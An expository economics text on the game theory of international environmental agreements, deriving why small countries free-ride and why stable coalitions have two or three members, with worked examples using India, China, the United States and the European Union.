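# Why Small Parties Free-Ride on Cooperative Agreements: Per-Capita Burdens, Unequal Gains and Stable Coalitions

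## Abatement agreements as a game of joining or staying out

International environmental agreements are treaties in which countries agree to limit harm that crosses borders, such as damage from greenhouse gases, sulphur emissions or chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, put their number at more than 140, excluding treaties between two countries. Economists study why some countries join and others stay out, and whether members do more than they would have done without the treaty. Much of their work concerns free-riding, which means benefiting from other countries' cuts while contributing less than the common interest requires. In a standard model of such treaties, small countries have the strongest incentive to free-ride.

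Abatement means cutting emissions or another shared harm below what a country would otherwise produce. It is a public good because nobody can exclude anyone else from the benefit, and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. Greenhouse gases mix evenly in the atmosphere, so a ton cut in one country does the same global good as a ton cut in any other (Finus 2004, *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*). But the country that makes the cut pays for it. Two countries in that position face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does better by not abating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both abated than if neither did.

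Firms within one country can solve this problem with a contract that a court will enforce, but governments mostly cannot. The International Court of Justice can try a case only if the accused state consents, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members find it in their own interest to stay. Finus distinguishes free-riding by staying out of a treaty from free-riding by joining it and then breaking its terms. The standard model deals with staying out and assumes that members keep their word. Barrett (1998) argues in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that this assumption matters little, because the worst a cheating member can do to the others is to behave as if it had left. A treaty that can deter leaving can therefore deter cheating as well.

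The record of participation in climate agreements is consistent with free-riding. When Finus wrote, 186 countries belonged to the UN's Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set no specific cuts, while only 38 had originally accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. This evidence is weak on its own, because the Kyoto negotiators asked only industrialised countries for ceilings. We can use a model to describe more exactly what free-riding would look like.

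### What one person gains and pays

Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, set out a version of the model in which countries differ in population and in nothing else. Their payoff function has one constant for the benefit of abatement and one for its cost. With units chosen so that both equal one, a person in country i gets

u_i = A − a_i²/2

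Here a_i is abatement per head in country i and P_i is the country's population, so the country abates P_i × a_i in total. World abatement, A, is the sum of these amounts over all countries.

The first term is the public good. Every person on earth gets the whole of A, however many others share it, and each further unit is worth as much as the last. The second term is the private cost. It is squared because a country makes its cheapest cuts first, so each extra unit per head costs more than the one before. At a level of a_i, a small increase in abatement per head costs each inhabitant a_i times that increase.

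Now suppose that a government cares only about its own people and takes the abatement of other countries as given. If it asks every inhabitant to do one small unit more, world abatement rises by P_i units, because P_i people each do their bit. Each inhabitant gains P_i and pays a_i. It pays to go on raising the burden until the two are equal, so a country acting alone chooses

a_i = P_i

Larger countries therefore do more per head even without an agreement, because more of the benefit of their cuts goes to their own people, and their governments count that benefit. A country of ten million people abates ten times as much per head as a country of one million, and a hundred times as much in total. Schmidt and colleagues show that this pattern does not depend on the squared cost. If governments act alone and use a carbon price (a charge on each ton emitted), each country's price is proportional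 to its population for any benefit and cost functions of the usual shape.

A government that counted the benefit to everyone in the world would apply the same reasoning to the world's population instead of its own, so it would set the same high target per head whatever the size of its country. In a world of a hundred equal countries, each country acting alone sets a target one hundredth as high.

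Two assumptions affect the rest of the analysis. First, each unit of abatement is worth the same however much there already is, so a country outside an agreement always does best by choosing a_i = P_i, whatever other countries do. Second, the model leaves out trade, so factories cannot move to countries with laxer rules.

### Joining, then setting targets

An abatement agreement creates a two-stage game. First, governments decide independently and simultaneously whether to join. The countries that join are the members and form a coalition; the rest are outsiders. The members then jointly set targets that maximise the total welfare of all their people, an assumption called the joint-welfare rule, while each outsider continues to act alone. Governments foresee the second stage when they decide whether to join, so solving the game starts with that stage.

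Under the joint-welfare rule, a coalition acts like a single country with the combined population of its members. By the reasoning above, every member's target per head equals that combined population. A new member therefore raises the target of every existing member and takes on the higher target itself.

Three identical countries, each with a population of one (one unit might be fifty million people), are enough to see the consequences.

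| Members | Member's target | World abatement | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3 | – | 2.5 |
| two | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| three | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | – |

With no agreement, each country abates 1, the total is 3, and each gets 3 − ½ = 2.5. If two countries form a coalition, each of them abates 2 and the third still abates 1. The members then get 5 − 2 = 3, up from 2.5, but the third gets 4.5 because it benefits from the extra abatement without abating more itself.

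A coalition has *internal stability* if no member would do better by leaving, and *external stability* if no outsider would do better by joining. Both tests assume that one country changes its decision while all the others keep theirs to join or stay out, and that the resulting coalition then sets new targets. A member's free-rider payoff is what it would get by leaving under these assumptions. Other assumptions about what happens after a country leaves change the results.

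The coalition of two passes both tests. If a member left, the agreement would end and its payoff would fall from 3 to 2.5. The outsider gets 4.5 whether or not it joins, so it has nothing to gain by joining. The coalition of all three also passes, but only just, because a member gets 4.5 whether it stays or leaves. Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, assume that an indifferent country joins, which gives a coalition of three, but if indifferent countries stay out, the coalition has two members. The only arrangement that fails is having no agreement, because a country with one willing partner gains by joining it.

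### Two or three members, however many countries

Three countries make cooperation look easier than it is. Take any number of identical countries, each with a population of one, and let k of them form a coalition. When one member leaves, its own abatement drops from k to 1, and each of the k − 1 countries it leaves behind lowers its target from k to k − 1. World abatement falls by 2(k − 1), and that is the leaver's loss. Its saving is the difference in cost, k²/2 − ½, which is the same as (k − 1)(k + 1)/2. Staying is worthwhile if

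2(k − 1) ≥ (k − 1)(k + 1)/2

and this reduces to k ≤ 3. The loss from leaving grows in step with the size of the coalition, whereas the saving grows roughly with its square, so beyond three members the saving wins. The total number of countries does not enter the condition at all. Nor does a coalition of one survive, since any outsider would gain by joining it. Stable coalitions have two members or three, whether the world has five countries or two hundred.

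In the FAO report, Barrett worked through a ten-country case using the same payoff function with different constants. Without a treaty, each country gets 3,800. With three members, each member gets 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty raises the world's total payoff from 38,000 to 57,200, but the total would be 200,000 if all ten countries joined. The stable treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain. With a hundred identical countries, the same formula gives about 0.12 per cent.

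The two stability tests come from the study of price-fixing. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, considered an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price, while the others sell as much as they like at that price. The firms outside always earn more than the members. A member will still stay if its departure would lower the price enough to outweigh the gain from selling freely. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that some stable cartel exists in any industry with a finite number of identical firms, whereas earlier economists had inferred that cartels must fall apart. In the paper's example, the only stable cartel has three firms, provided the industry has at least four.

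Ten years later economists applied the idea to treaties. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, showed that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similarly pessimistic result. In a recent review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) credit these two articles with the finding that, without further incentives, typically two or three countries join.

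The number of countries in a stable agreement depends on the shape of the benefits and costs. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi, 2002) solves the main model in the literature and finds two, three or four members whenever the world has at least five countries. Barrett's report for the FAO compares four pairs of benefit and cost functions. One pair supports no agreement. Another, in which each additional unit of abatement brings a smaller benefit, can support anything from no members to all countries, depending on the constants in those functions.

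### The paradox of cooperation

Barrett found that when many countries share the problem, a treaty attracts most of them only if full cooperation would bring little more than countries achieve by acting alone. Agreements therefore achieve least where the potential gains are greatest. Finus and McGinty restate what Barrett called the paradox of cooperation: stable coalitions are either small, or large where they are hardly needed.

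This happens because a coalition can punish a member for leaving only by abating less itself, which it does because abating less is then in its own interest. In a treaty with many members, one departure makes little difference to the rest, so they lower their targets only slightly. Where abatement is also expensive, the leaver saves a great deal, and the small punishment is not enough to deter it.

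Barrett found the same pattern in a repeated game, where countries can punish a defector later. He required that the punishers not be tempted to forgive the defector and resume cooperation, because otherwise the threat would not be credible. In one calculation in the FAO report, rich countries pay poorer ones to conserve species. Barrett held the benefits fixed and lowered the cost of conservation by a factor of ten, and then by ten again. The largest group able to sustain full cooperation rose from 3 countries to 7 and then to 23, while the gain from full cooperation among twenty donors, compared with each acting alone, fell from 182.3 to 12.4 and then to 0.2. In his 1998 paper, where each country chooses once whether to cooperate, Barrett concluded that some 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small, "when a global agreement isn't really needed".

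The paradox rested largely on simulations until Finus, Furini and Rohrer gave a full analytical proof in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, thirty years after the original article. Karp and Simon (2013), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, dropped the specific formulas used in earlier work and identified conditions under which a stable coalition can be large even when the gains are large. In their general setting, cheaper abatement can also bring in more members, contrary to the leading special cases. The pessimistic conclusion is therefore well supported for the formulas economists usually use, including the one above, but less certain for others.

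When countries are identical, it is also unclear which of them will join. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, describe the decision as a game of chicken, in which each country would like others to form the coalition but would rather join than have no coalition. In the ten-country example, any three countries could form the coalition, but each would rather be one of the seven that stay out. Barrett admitted in the FAO report that it is hard to see how the countries would arrive at such an outcome. He added that the difficulty eases when countries differ, because some then gain more from joining than others. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, countries differ only in population.

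## What joining costs a small party and what it brings

Schmidt and colleagues calculate how the choice a country faces about joining varies with its size. The choice depends only on P, the population of the country deciding, and R, the combined population of the other members, both measured in the same unit.

The calculation compares what one inhabitant gets if the country joins with what they get if it stays out, assuming every other country keeps its decision, as in the stability tests. A member considering leaving makes the same comparison in reverse.

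### The derivation

Let P be the country's population and R the combined population of the existing members. If the country stays out, its target for effort per head is P and the members' target is R. If it joins, every member's target is R + P. Joining therefore raises the newcomer's target by R and each existing member's target by P.

A small newcomer gets the same abatement target per head as every other member. If two members' targets per head differed, the coalition could save money without changing its total abatement by shifting some of it to the member with the lower target, where the next unit is cheaper. A coalition that maximises its members' total welfare makes every such saving, so it sets equal targets per head.

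Now compare the payoffs. Let B stand for the abatement of countries that stay out in either case. If the country also stays out, it abates P² in total and the members abate R², so each of its inhabitants gets

B + R² + P² − P²/2 = B + R² + P²/2

If it joins, the enlarged coalition abates (R + P)², and each inhabitant gets

B + (R + P)² − (R + P)²/2 = B + (R + P)²/2

The second payoff minus the first is the effect of joining on one inhabitant:

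R × P − R²/2

A country's net gain from joining is zero or more if it meets the participation condition, 2P ≥ R, where P is its population and R is the combined population of the other members. It gains only if it has more than half as many people as the other members together, and is indifferent at exactly half.

### The two parts of the effect

The negative part, R²/2, comes from the country's own tougher target. At a target of P, the country has already made every cut that pays for itself. Each further unit per head still brings each inhabitant P but costs slightly more than the one before. The first costs barely more than P, and the last, which raises the target to P + R, costs R more than it brings. The shortfall grows evenly from zero to R over R units, so it averages R/2 and adds up to R²/2.

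That figure is net of the climate benefit the country gets from its own extra cuts. It does not depend on P, because every newcomer has to go R units beyond its own break-even point. A country of ten million people therefore loses the same amount per head from these cuts as a country of sixty million.

The positive part, R × P, arises because each of the R people in the other member countries abates P more. The newcomer's inhabitants benefit from the whole increase and bear none of its cost. The gain is proportional to the newcomer's size because the other members raise their target further when a larger country joins.

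Schmidt and colleagues sum up the position of a small newcomer as "little to gain but a lot to lose". The split shows that only the gain depends on size. A small country has as much to lose per head as a large one but gains less, so it stays out. Equivalently, joining is worthwhile for the newcomer only if the other members raise their effort by at least half. Their target rises from R to R + P, so P must be at least R/2.

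### Joining a coalition of a hundred

Suppose the other members have a combined population of 100. The gains and losses below are per inhabitant of the joining country.

| Population of the joining country | Its own target | The others' target | Gain from the others' effort | Loss from its own target | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 → 110 | 100 → 110 | 1,000 | 5,000 | −4,000 |
| 50 | 50 → 150 | 100 → 150 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
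| 60 | 60 → 160 | 100 → 160 | 6,000 | 5,000 | +1,000 |

If the country of 10 joins, it has to raise its target elevenfold, while the others raise theirs by a tenth. Leaving aside what other outsiders do, each of its inhabitants gets 10,050 if the country stays out and 6,050 if it joins. For the country of 50, the two effects cancel and the payoff per inhabitant is 11,250 either way. For the country of 60, joining raises the payoff from 11,800 to 12,800.

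When the small country joins, it and the other members always add the same number of tons of abatement, R × P. Its ten people abate 100 tons more each and the hundred people in the other member countries abate 10 tons more each, so each side adds 1,000 tons. World abatement rises by 2,000 tons, which brings everyone in the world a benefit of 2,000. But the small country has fewer people to share the work, so each of them bears 6,000 more in abatement costs, compared with 1,050 more for each person in the other member countries. Each person in the small country ends up 4,000 worse off, while each person in the other member countries ends up 950 better off. People in countries outside the agreement get the 2,000 benefit and bear none of the added cost.

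The coalition as a whole gains because its winners outnumber its losers ten to one. The hundred people gain 95,000 in total and the ten lose 40,000. Finus and McGinty prove that, for payoffs of this kind, the total payoff of the members, newcomer included, goes up whenever a country joins. The small country still stays out because joining would make its own people worse off.

Whether a country counts as small depends on the size of the coalition it would join. The same country of 10 would gain 50 per head by joining a single partner of 10, which is the most it can gain by joining any coalition. It would break even with partners totalling 20 and lose 4,000 per head with partners totalling 100. The more people already cooperate, the higher the common target and the worse the terms for a small newcomer. The country still benefits from a large coalition if it stays outside. It gets 10,050 per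 head as an outsider to a coalition of 100, far more than it could get by cooperating with one neighbour.

### What drops out of the condition

The participation condition does not depend on how bad the shared harm is or how much it costs to reduce. Schmidt and colleagues give benefits and costs a constant each, and the two constants multiply the gain and the loss from joining by the same factor. If climate damage were twice as severe, every government would double its target and both the gain and the loss would be four times as large, so the same countries would gain from joining. World population does not affect the condition either, because outsiders abate the same amount whatever the country decides.

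Finus and McGinty reach the same condition by another route. They allow countries to differ in any way in their benefits and costs, and they find that member i does not gain by leaving if

2β_i × Σ(1/β_j) ≥ (Σα_j / α_i)²

where the sums run over the other members. Here α_i is the country's share of the world's benefit from a unit of abatement, and β_i measures how steeply its costs rise as it abates more. If countries differ only in population, α_i is proportional to P. The cost slope β_i is proportional to 1/P, because a country with twice as many people can spread the same total cut over twice as many heads. The left side then becomes 2R/P and the right side (R/P)², which leaves 2P ≥ R.

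The threshold of one half depends slightly on the assumption that the cost per head rises with the square of abatement. If it rose with the cube, the threshold would be about 52 per cent of the other members' total population. If it rose with abatement to the power of 1.5, the threshold would be about 46 per cent.

### The premises and what each contributes

The condition assumes that countries differ only in population, that each unit of abatement is worth the same, and that members set targets by the joint-welfare rule. It also assumes that the other members stay if one leaves, that nobody offers payments or imposes penalties, and that governments consider only their own people.

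The loss from a tougher target is the same for every newcomer because countries differ only in population, so people everywhere have the same benefits and costs. If size means something else, the result can reverse. Kolstad (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, measures size by the emissions a country would produce if it did not abate. Every country, whatever its size, gets the same benefit from a ton cut anywhere. Each ton costs the same to cut, so a country cuts either everything or nothing. In this setting, a stable coalition has just enough members to make cutting worthwhile for the group, so if one leaves, the others stop cutting.

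Kolstad concludes that a country's size affects how much the coalition abates but not the country's incentive to join. This seems too strong when members are very unequal. Suppose that governments are purely self-interested, and that each ton costs 1 to cut and brings every country a benefit of 0.5. Two members are then enough to cover the cost of cutting. If they emit 10 tons and 1 ton, together they cut 11, and each gets 5.5. The larger country could get 10 by leaving and continuing to emit, whereas the smaller would get only 1. The larger country therefore has a reason to leave, because its costs grow with its size and its benefits do not. The argument about small countries depends on benefits that grow with population, as they do when a government adds up the gains of all its inhabitants.

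Because each unit of abatement is assumed to be worth the same, outsiders' abatement, B, adds the same amount to both payoffs and cancels. If additional cuts were worth less as the total rose, outsiders would abate less when the coalition abated more, and the newcomer would lose part of what it gained from the other members. Finus and McGinty point out that this reaction can be strong enough to make two countries worse off in total after they form a coalition.

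The joint-welfare rule produces both the burden and the gain from joining. It commits the newcomer to the full common target, and it makes the other members raise their target when someone joins. Without that increase, joining would bring the newcomer nothing. Schmidt and colleagues describe a joining country as handing its climate policy to a planner who acts for the whole coalition, so it cannot bargain for a lighter burden. If the other hundred people still raised their target to 110, the country of 10 would gain from joining at any target of its own up to about 54, but the rule requires 110.

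How the others respond to an exit matters even more. Suppose the hundred people live in ten countries of 10 each, the country in question is an eleventh of the same size, and there is nobody else in the world. If all eleven cooperate, each person gets 6,050. If one country leaves and the other ten carry on with a lower target, each of its people gets 10,050. If its exit makes the whole agreement collapse, each of them gets 1,050. Finus and McGinty call it the weakest punishment for leaving if the others carry on, and the harshest if they all split up. Grabisch and colleagues say this difference in assumptions entirely explains why coalitions are small in one branch of the literature and all-inclusive in another.

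Without payments, the hundred people who gain 95,000 cannot give the ten who lose the 40,000 that would compensate them. Schmidt and colleagues justify leaving payments out by arguing that the joint-welfare rule gives everyone in the coalition the same payoff, which a payment would disturb. This is a weak reason, because a payment between members doesn't change the total welfare that the rule maximises. The absence of penalties also removes a reason to join. A country of 10 would join if a penalty for staying out, such as lost trade, reduced each person's payoff by more than 4,000.

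Finally, the small country loses from a tougher target only because its government ignores foreigners. Suppose the 110 people in the example are the whole world and the government gives all their interests equal weight. It would set a target of 110 per head whether or not it joined, so joining would add nothing to its people's burden and would still cause the other 100 people to do more.

### The "too small to matter" argument

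Another reason people often give for small countries to do little about climate change is that their emissions are a tiny part of the total. McCarthy (2026), in *Ireland’s tiny contribution to global emissions*, applies this argument to Ireland, whose success would contribute little if other countries did too little. Murray, in *How the 'we're just one per cent of global emissions' gambit*, finds that the argument is used well beyond small states. Tony Blair and Kemi Badenoch have both made it about the United Kingdom, and a study found it in economies that together produce more than a fifth of the world's emissions.

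The figures behind this argument are correct. Garcia-Gibson (2022) calls the reasoning faulty but reports that all but 15 countries each emit less than 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, and that most emit less than 0.1 per cent. Ritchie, in *Why “my country only emits 1% of emissions” is no excuse*, checked whether rich countries look small only because they import goods made elsewhere. Counting the emissions from those goods pushes only Germany above 2 per cent, so most rich countries could still make the argument.

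But the same reasoning would excuse nearly everyone. According to the Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026), the countries that each produced less than 2 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide in 2024 together produced 32.8 per cent, slightly more than China. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, argues that if 1 per cent is too little to matter, a country with 2 per cent can excuse itself by pointing to one with 5 per cent, and so on up to China. Even China, whose share the institute puts at 28 per cent, could solve only about a quarter of the problem by itself.

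The argument is about what a country should do alone, and it compares the country's cuts with the size of the whole problem. That comparison doesn't affect a country's choice in the model of Schmidt and colleagues. A cut is worth making if it brings the country's own people more than it costs them, however small it is beside the world total. The country of 10 therefore sets a target of 10 per head, which is low but not zero. The target is low because the government counts few people, not because the country's share of emissions is small.

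The participation condition concerns a country's effect on what others do, and that effect can be large. When the country of 10 joins the coalition of 100, world abatement rises by about a fifth, from 10,100 to 12,100, leaving other outsiders aside. The newcomer has only one eleventh of the enlarged coalition's people, and half of the increase comes from the existing members. The country stays out because most of the benefit goes to other people, so its government would be wrong to justify the decision by saying that the country is too small to matter.

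In the model, a country can change what others do only by joining or leaving, but in practice there may be other ways. Greaker, Golombek and Hoel (2018), in *Global impact of national climate policy in the Nordic countries*, accept that the Nordic countries' own cuts have small global effects. They judge research into clean technology to be the most promising way for such countries to influence decisions elsewhere, though they find the Nordic effort fragmented and without a clear aim of doing so. Ritchie makes a similar point about rich countries, whose spending on low-carbon technology makes it cheaper for the rest of the world. A small country that can lower other countries' costs may have more influence than its population suggests, with or without a treaty.

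The economist Mancur Olson claimed that the small members of a group contribute less than their share to a common good. This claim about the size of contributions is easy to confuse with the participation condition, which is about whether a country accepts a common target. The example contains both. As an outsider, the country of 10 has about 9 per cent of the 110 people but provides about 1 per cent of their abatement, the disproportion Olson described. As a member, it would provide 9 per cent, and its people would each be 4,000 worse off.

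## Which countries a stable agreement can include

In a stable agreement, every member has to meet the participation condition at the same time. A country can meet it and still not be part of a stable agreement, because its entry may cause another member to leave.

A member stays if 2P ≥ R. Adding P to both sides gives 3P ≥ R + P, and R + P is the population of the whole coalition. A member therefore stays only if it has at least a third of the coalition's people.

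### At most two members, and the largest is one of them

Schmidt and colleagues assume that no two countries have exactly the same population. Four or more members cannot each have at least a third of the coalition's people, and three can only if their populations are equal. So when all populations differ, a stable agreement has at most two members. Schmidt and colleagues show this by starting with three equal countries, each indifferent between staying and leaving, and then shrinking one. With populations of 50, 50 and 49, the smallest country leaves because twice its population is 98, which is less than the other two countries' combined population of 100.

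The largest country belongs to every stable agreement because it would gain by joining any agreement that left it out. If two other countries have formed an agreement, the largest has more people than either, so twice its population exceeds their combined population, and it gains by joining. It also gains by joining any smaller country that is the only member.

That leaves the largest country and at most one partner. The largest never wants to leave, since it has more than half of the pair's people. The partner stays if it has at least half as many people as the largest. If even the second-largest country is too small, the largest is the only member and sets the target it would have set without a treaty, so the agreement changes nothing. If the second-largest has exactly half as many people as the largest, it is indifferent between staying and leaving, and either outcome is stable.

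The outcome in which no country joins also passes the two tests as stated, because a country that became the only member would keep the same target and gain nothing. The proposition does not cover this case, and the convention that an indifferent country joins rules it out.

The proof also assumes open membership, so any country may join without the members' consent. Suppose three countries have populations of 100, 40 and 35. The two smaller ones could cooperate, since 35 is more than half of 40. The country of 100 would gain by joining them if they stayed, but both would then leave, because neither has a third of the 175 people. Each of the large country's inhabitants would end up with a payoff of 7,825, compared with 10,625 if it had stayed out. A large country that foresaw this would not join, and two small countries that could refuse it entry would keep their agreement. The claim that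 the largest country always joins is therefore less secure than the limit of two members, which follows from the members' incentives to leave.

### When a smaller country takes the second place

The largest country's partner is usually the second largest, but it need not be. Call the populations of the largest and second-largest countries P_1 and P_2, and that of some smaller country P_k. The smaller country can hold the second place if it passes two tests:

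- It must have at least half as many people as the largest country, or it would leave: 2P_k ≥ P_1.
- The second-largest country must not gain by joining as a third member: 2P_2 ≤ P_1 + P_k.

Schmidt and colleagues combine these conditions into P_k ≥ max{P_1/2, 2P_2 − P_1}. The second condition requires the gap between the smaller country and the second largest to be no bigger than the gap between the second largest and the largest.

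With populations of 100, 90 and 85, the gaps between successive countries are 10 and 5, so the country of 100 can pair with either of the others. If the third country had 75 people instead of 85, the gap between the second and third would be 15. The country of 90 would then join the pair of 100 and 75, and the country of 75 would leave.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that even where two pairs are possible, the two largest countries are the natural pair to expect, because the second largest gains more from joining. In the example, joining the country of 100 brings each inhabitant 4,000 if the newcomer is the country of 90 and 3,500 if it is the country of 85. But each of these two countries does far better if the other joins instead. The country of 90 gets 25,275 per head as a member and 38,275 if the country of 85 takes its place. The country of 85 gets 25,212.5 as a member and 39,712.5 as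 an outsider. The difference of 500 in the gain from joining is small compared with the 13,000 or more that either country gains by staying out while the other joins, so the government that first convinced the other that it would stay out would probably get to do so. The two largest countries are therefore only a reasonable guess here.

The problem disappears when populations are far enough apart, as they are in both of the examples that follow.

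### India and China without the United States

*Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* lists UN projections for mid-2026 of 1.48 billion people in India and 1.41 billion in China. Worldometer's *most populous countries* gives 1,476.6 million and 1,412.9 million, with the United States third at 349.0 million.

India has the largest population, so it belongs to any stable agreement. A partner needs at least half of India's population, or 738 million people. China has nearly twice that, and no other country has half of it, so India and China form the only stable pair. The United States would need about 1,445 million people to gain by joining them, which would make it the second-largest country, ahead of China.

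The pair would break up only if China's population fell below half of India's, so small errors in the population figures don't change this result, and neither will the next few decades of population change. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) reports that China's population has already peaked and projects that India's will keep growing through 2054.

As a forecast of who will sign a climate treaty, the example is worth little, because countries in the model differ only in population.

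### The European Union and the United States without Japan

Now suppose that only the United States, Japan and the European Union, which decides as one party, are willing to consider an agreement. India, China and the rest of the world stay outside whatever happens, so they don't affect the choice.

The Union has about 450 million people, the United States 349.0 million and Japan 122.4 million. The United States joins because it has well over half the Union's population. Japan would then be joining a coalition of 799 million, and it would need about 400 million people to gain from that. Japan also cannot replace the United States as the Union's partner, because it has less than half the Union's population. The United States would remain the partner for any Union population up to 698 million, so the Union's exact size hardly matters.

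The table compares four decisions, with populations in millions. The last column gives each inhabitant's gain from the other parties' extra effort as a percentage of their loss from their own party's tougher target. A party joins if the figure is at least 100 per cent.

| Party deciding | Existing members | Its own target | The others' target | Gain as a share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | India | 1,413 → 2,890 | 1,477 → 2,890 | 191% |
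| United States | India and China | 349 → 3,239 | 2,890 → 3,239 | 24% |
| United States | European Union | 349 → 799 | 450 → 799 | 155% |
| Japan | European Union and United States | 122 → 921 | 799 → 921 | 31% |

The United States appears twice, with opposite results, because it is small beside India and China and large beside the European Union.

The second agreement is also fragile. If India became a candidate, it would gain by joining the Union and the United States, and both of them would then leave. The only stable pair would again be India and China, because even the whole Union has too few people to form one with India.

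### What the world loses

Each country that stays out leaves a gain unused, and its size follows from the calculation in the previous section. Joining changes the payoff of each of the newcomer's P inhabitants by RP − R²/2. The existing members' position is the mirror image. Their target rises by P, and the newcomer's people abate R more each, so each of the R people in the existing members gains RP − P²/2. Multiplying each change by the number of people and adding the two gives

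P(RP − R²/2) + R(RP − P²/2) = RP(R + P)/2

This joint surplus is positive for every newcomer, however small. For the country of 10 and the coalition of 100, it is 55,000. Whenever a country loses by joining, the existing members together gain more than twice what it loses. The ratio of their gain to its loss is (2R − P)/(R − 2P), which is close to two for a tiny newcomer and rises with the newcomer's size.

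If Japan joined the agreement with the Union and the United States, its people would lose 27 million in the model's units and the other two parties would gain 72 million. The three parties' total abatement would rise by 30 per cent. If the United States joined India and China in an agreement, it would lose 1.1 billion and they would gain 2.7 billion.

The same reasoning applies to each additional country, so the joint surplus grows until every country has joined. The world has about 8.3 billion people, according to Worldometer, so the target under full cooperation would be 8,300 per head, compared with 2,890 for an agreement between India and China alone. Together, those two countries abate twice as much as they would separately. This raises world abatement from about 7 per cent of the full-cooperation level to about 13 per cent, and achieves about a tenth of the welfare gain from full cooperation.

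### Blocs that count as one country

If size keeps small countries out, they might negotiate as one, and in the model this works. For example, suppose there is one country of size 100 and six of size 10, and the six hand their decision to a common authority. The bloc counts as a country of size 60, which is more than half of 100, so it gains by joining the agreement.

| What the six countries do | Payoff per head in the six |
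|---|---|
| All stay out and act separately | 10,550 |
| All stay out and set a common target | 11,800 |
| All join the country of 100 as a bloc | 12,800 |

Everyone in the six countries does best as part of a bloc that joins. But if one country quit the bloc while the other five stayed in the agreement, its people would get 22,550 each, because 150 other people would be abating 150 per head. Each of the six faces this temptation. The other five would have 50 people, half of 100, so they would be indifferent between staying in the agreement and leaving it, and a second departure would give the remaining four a reason to leave. Forming a bloc only moves the free-rider problem inside it, and the bloc works if something prevents its members from leaving one at a time.

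A new bloc can also push out an existing member. If Japan and Indonesia, which has 287.9 million people, acted as one party of 410 million, they would gain by joining the Union and the United States. The United States would then have less than a third of the enlarged coalition's population and would leave, making the Union and the new bloc the stable agreement. The limit of two members applies to parties of any kind.

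The European Union is an example of a bloc that binds its members. It puts forward one joint target in climate negotiations and divides the work internally. Under the Kyoto Protocol, its fifteen members at the time promised a combined cut of 8 per cent from 1990 levels. Within that total, Luxembourg had to cut its emissions by 28 per cent, while Portugal could raise its own by 27 per cent. For 2030, the Union's Effort Sharing Regulation gives each of its 27 members a target for sectors such as road transport, buildings and farming. The required cuts from 2005 levels range from 10 per cent in Bulgaria to 50 per cent in several of the richest countries, including Germany and Denmark. Power stations and heavy industry come under a common carbon market instead.

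The carbon market resembles the policy of the model's planner, who would set one carbon price everywhere, but the national targets do not because they depend largely on income per head.

If the European Union were only an abatement agreement that governments could quit at will, all 27 members would gain by quitting under the participation condition. Germany, the largest, has 83.6 million people, less than a fifth of the total, and would need a third to meet the condition. But the Union's climate targets are law. The European Commission can take a government that breaks the law to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines if the government ignores its judgment. A government also cannot drop the climate rules without leaving the Union and losing the other benefits of membership. Britain left in 2020 for reasons that had little to do with climate, and it kept the target of net zero emissions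 by 2050 that it had written into law the year before. One departure is thin evidence that members do not leave in order to abate less.

### From how many to which ones

In the benchmark case of identical countries, two or three join, and the model does not determine which ones. Grabisch and colleagues note that most of the literature assumes identical countries, so only the number of members matters. In one dynamic model they review, Rubio and Ulph have to choose the members at random in each period.

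When countries differ in population, a stable agreement has only two members. The agreement of three depended on an exact tie, which any difference in size breaks. One member is the largest country, and the other is the second largest or a country only slightly smaller than that. Who joins therefore remains uncertain only where several countries are nearly the same size.

Unequal populations also change how much a stable agreement achieves. If the world consisted of 195 identical countries, a stable agreement of three would capture about 0.03 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. A stable agreement between India and China would capture about 10 per cent, because more than a third of the world's people live there.

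## What makes a party small: population, income, damage and cost

The participation condition measures a country's size by its population because countries in Schmidt and colleagues' model differ only in population. Real countries also differ in national income, in how much they stand to lose from the shared harm, and in how much it costs them to reduce it. Economists have used all of these as measures of size, and the choice affects which countries belong in an agreement. The United States is too small by population to join India and China, but it has the largest national income in the world.

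### Size when nobody has signed anything

Most work on country size concerns what countries contribute to a public good without an agreement. Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *The Exploitation Hypothesis in a Public Good Economy*, distinguish three reasons why one country may bear more than its share of the burden. In their model, each country divides a fixed income between its own consumption and the public good, taking the others' contributions as given.

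If countries differ only in income, each contributor gives whatever it has above the same level of private consumption. Richer contributors therefore give a larger share of their income, and countries with incomes at or below that level give nothing. If countries differ only in how much they care about the good, those that care more give more. If they differ only in productivity, meaning how much of the good a unit of money buys, the more productive ones give more and end up worse off than the others, which Buchholz and Sandler call the "curse of being more productive".

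These effects can cancel out. In one example, one country is twice as rich as another but puts half as much weight on the public good, and each gives a quarter of its income. In another, the richer country is half as productive as the other, and each gives a third of its income.

Shrestha and Feehan (2003), in *Contributions to International Public Goods and the Notion of Country Size*, found no consistent notion of size in this literature and proposed measuring it as national income adjusted for how much the country wants the good. By that measure, contributors are always larger than free-riders, but a larger contributor does not always give more. Among contributors of equal size, the one with the stronger preference gives less. In Buchholz and Sandler's first example, both countries have a size of 1 when income is multiplied by the weight the country puts on the good. The country with the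 stronger preference gives 0.25 and the other gives 0.5, because the first has less income.

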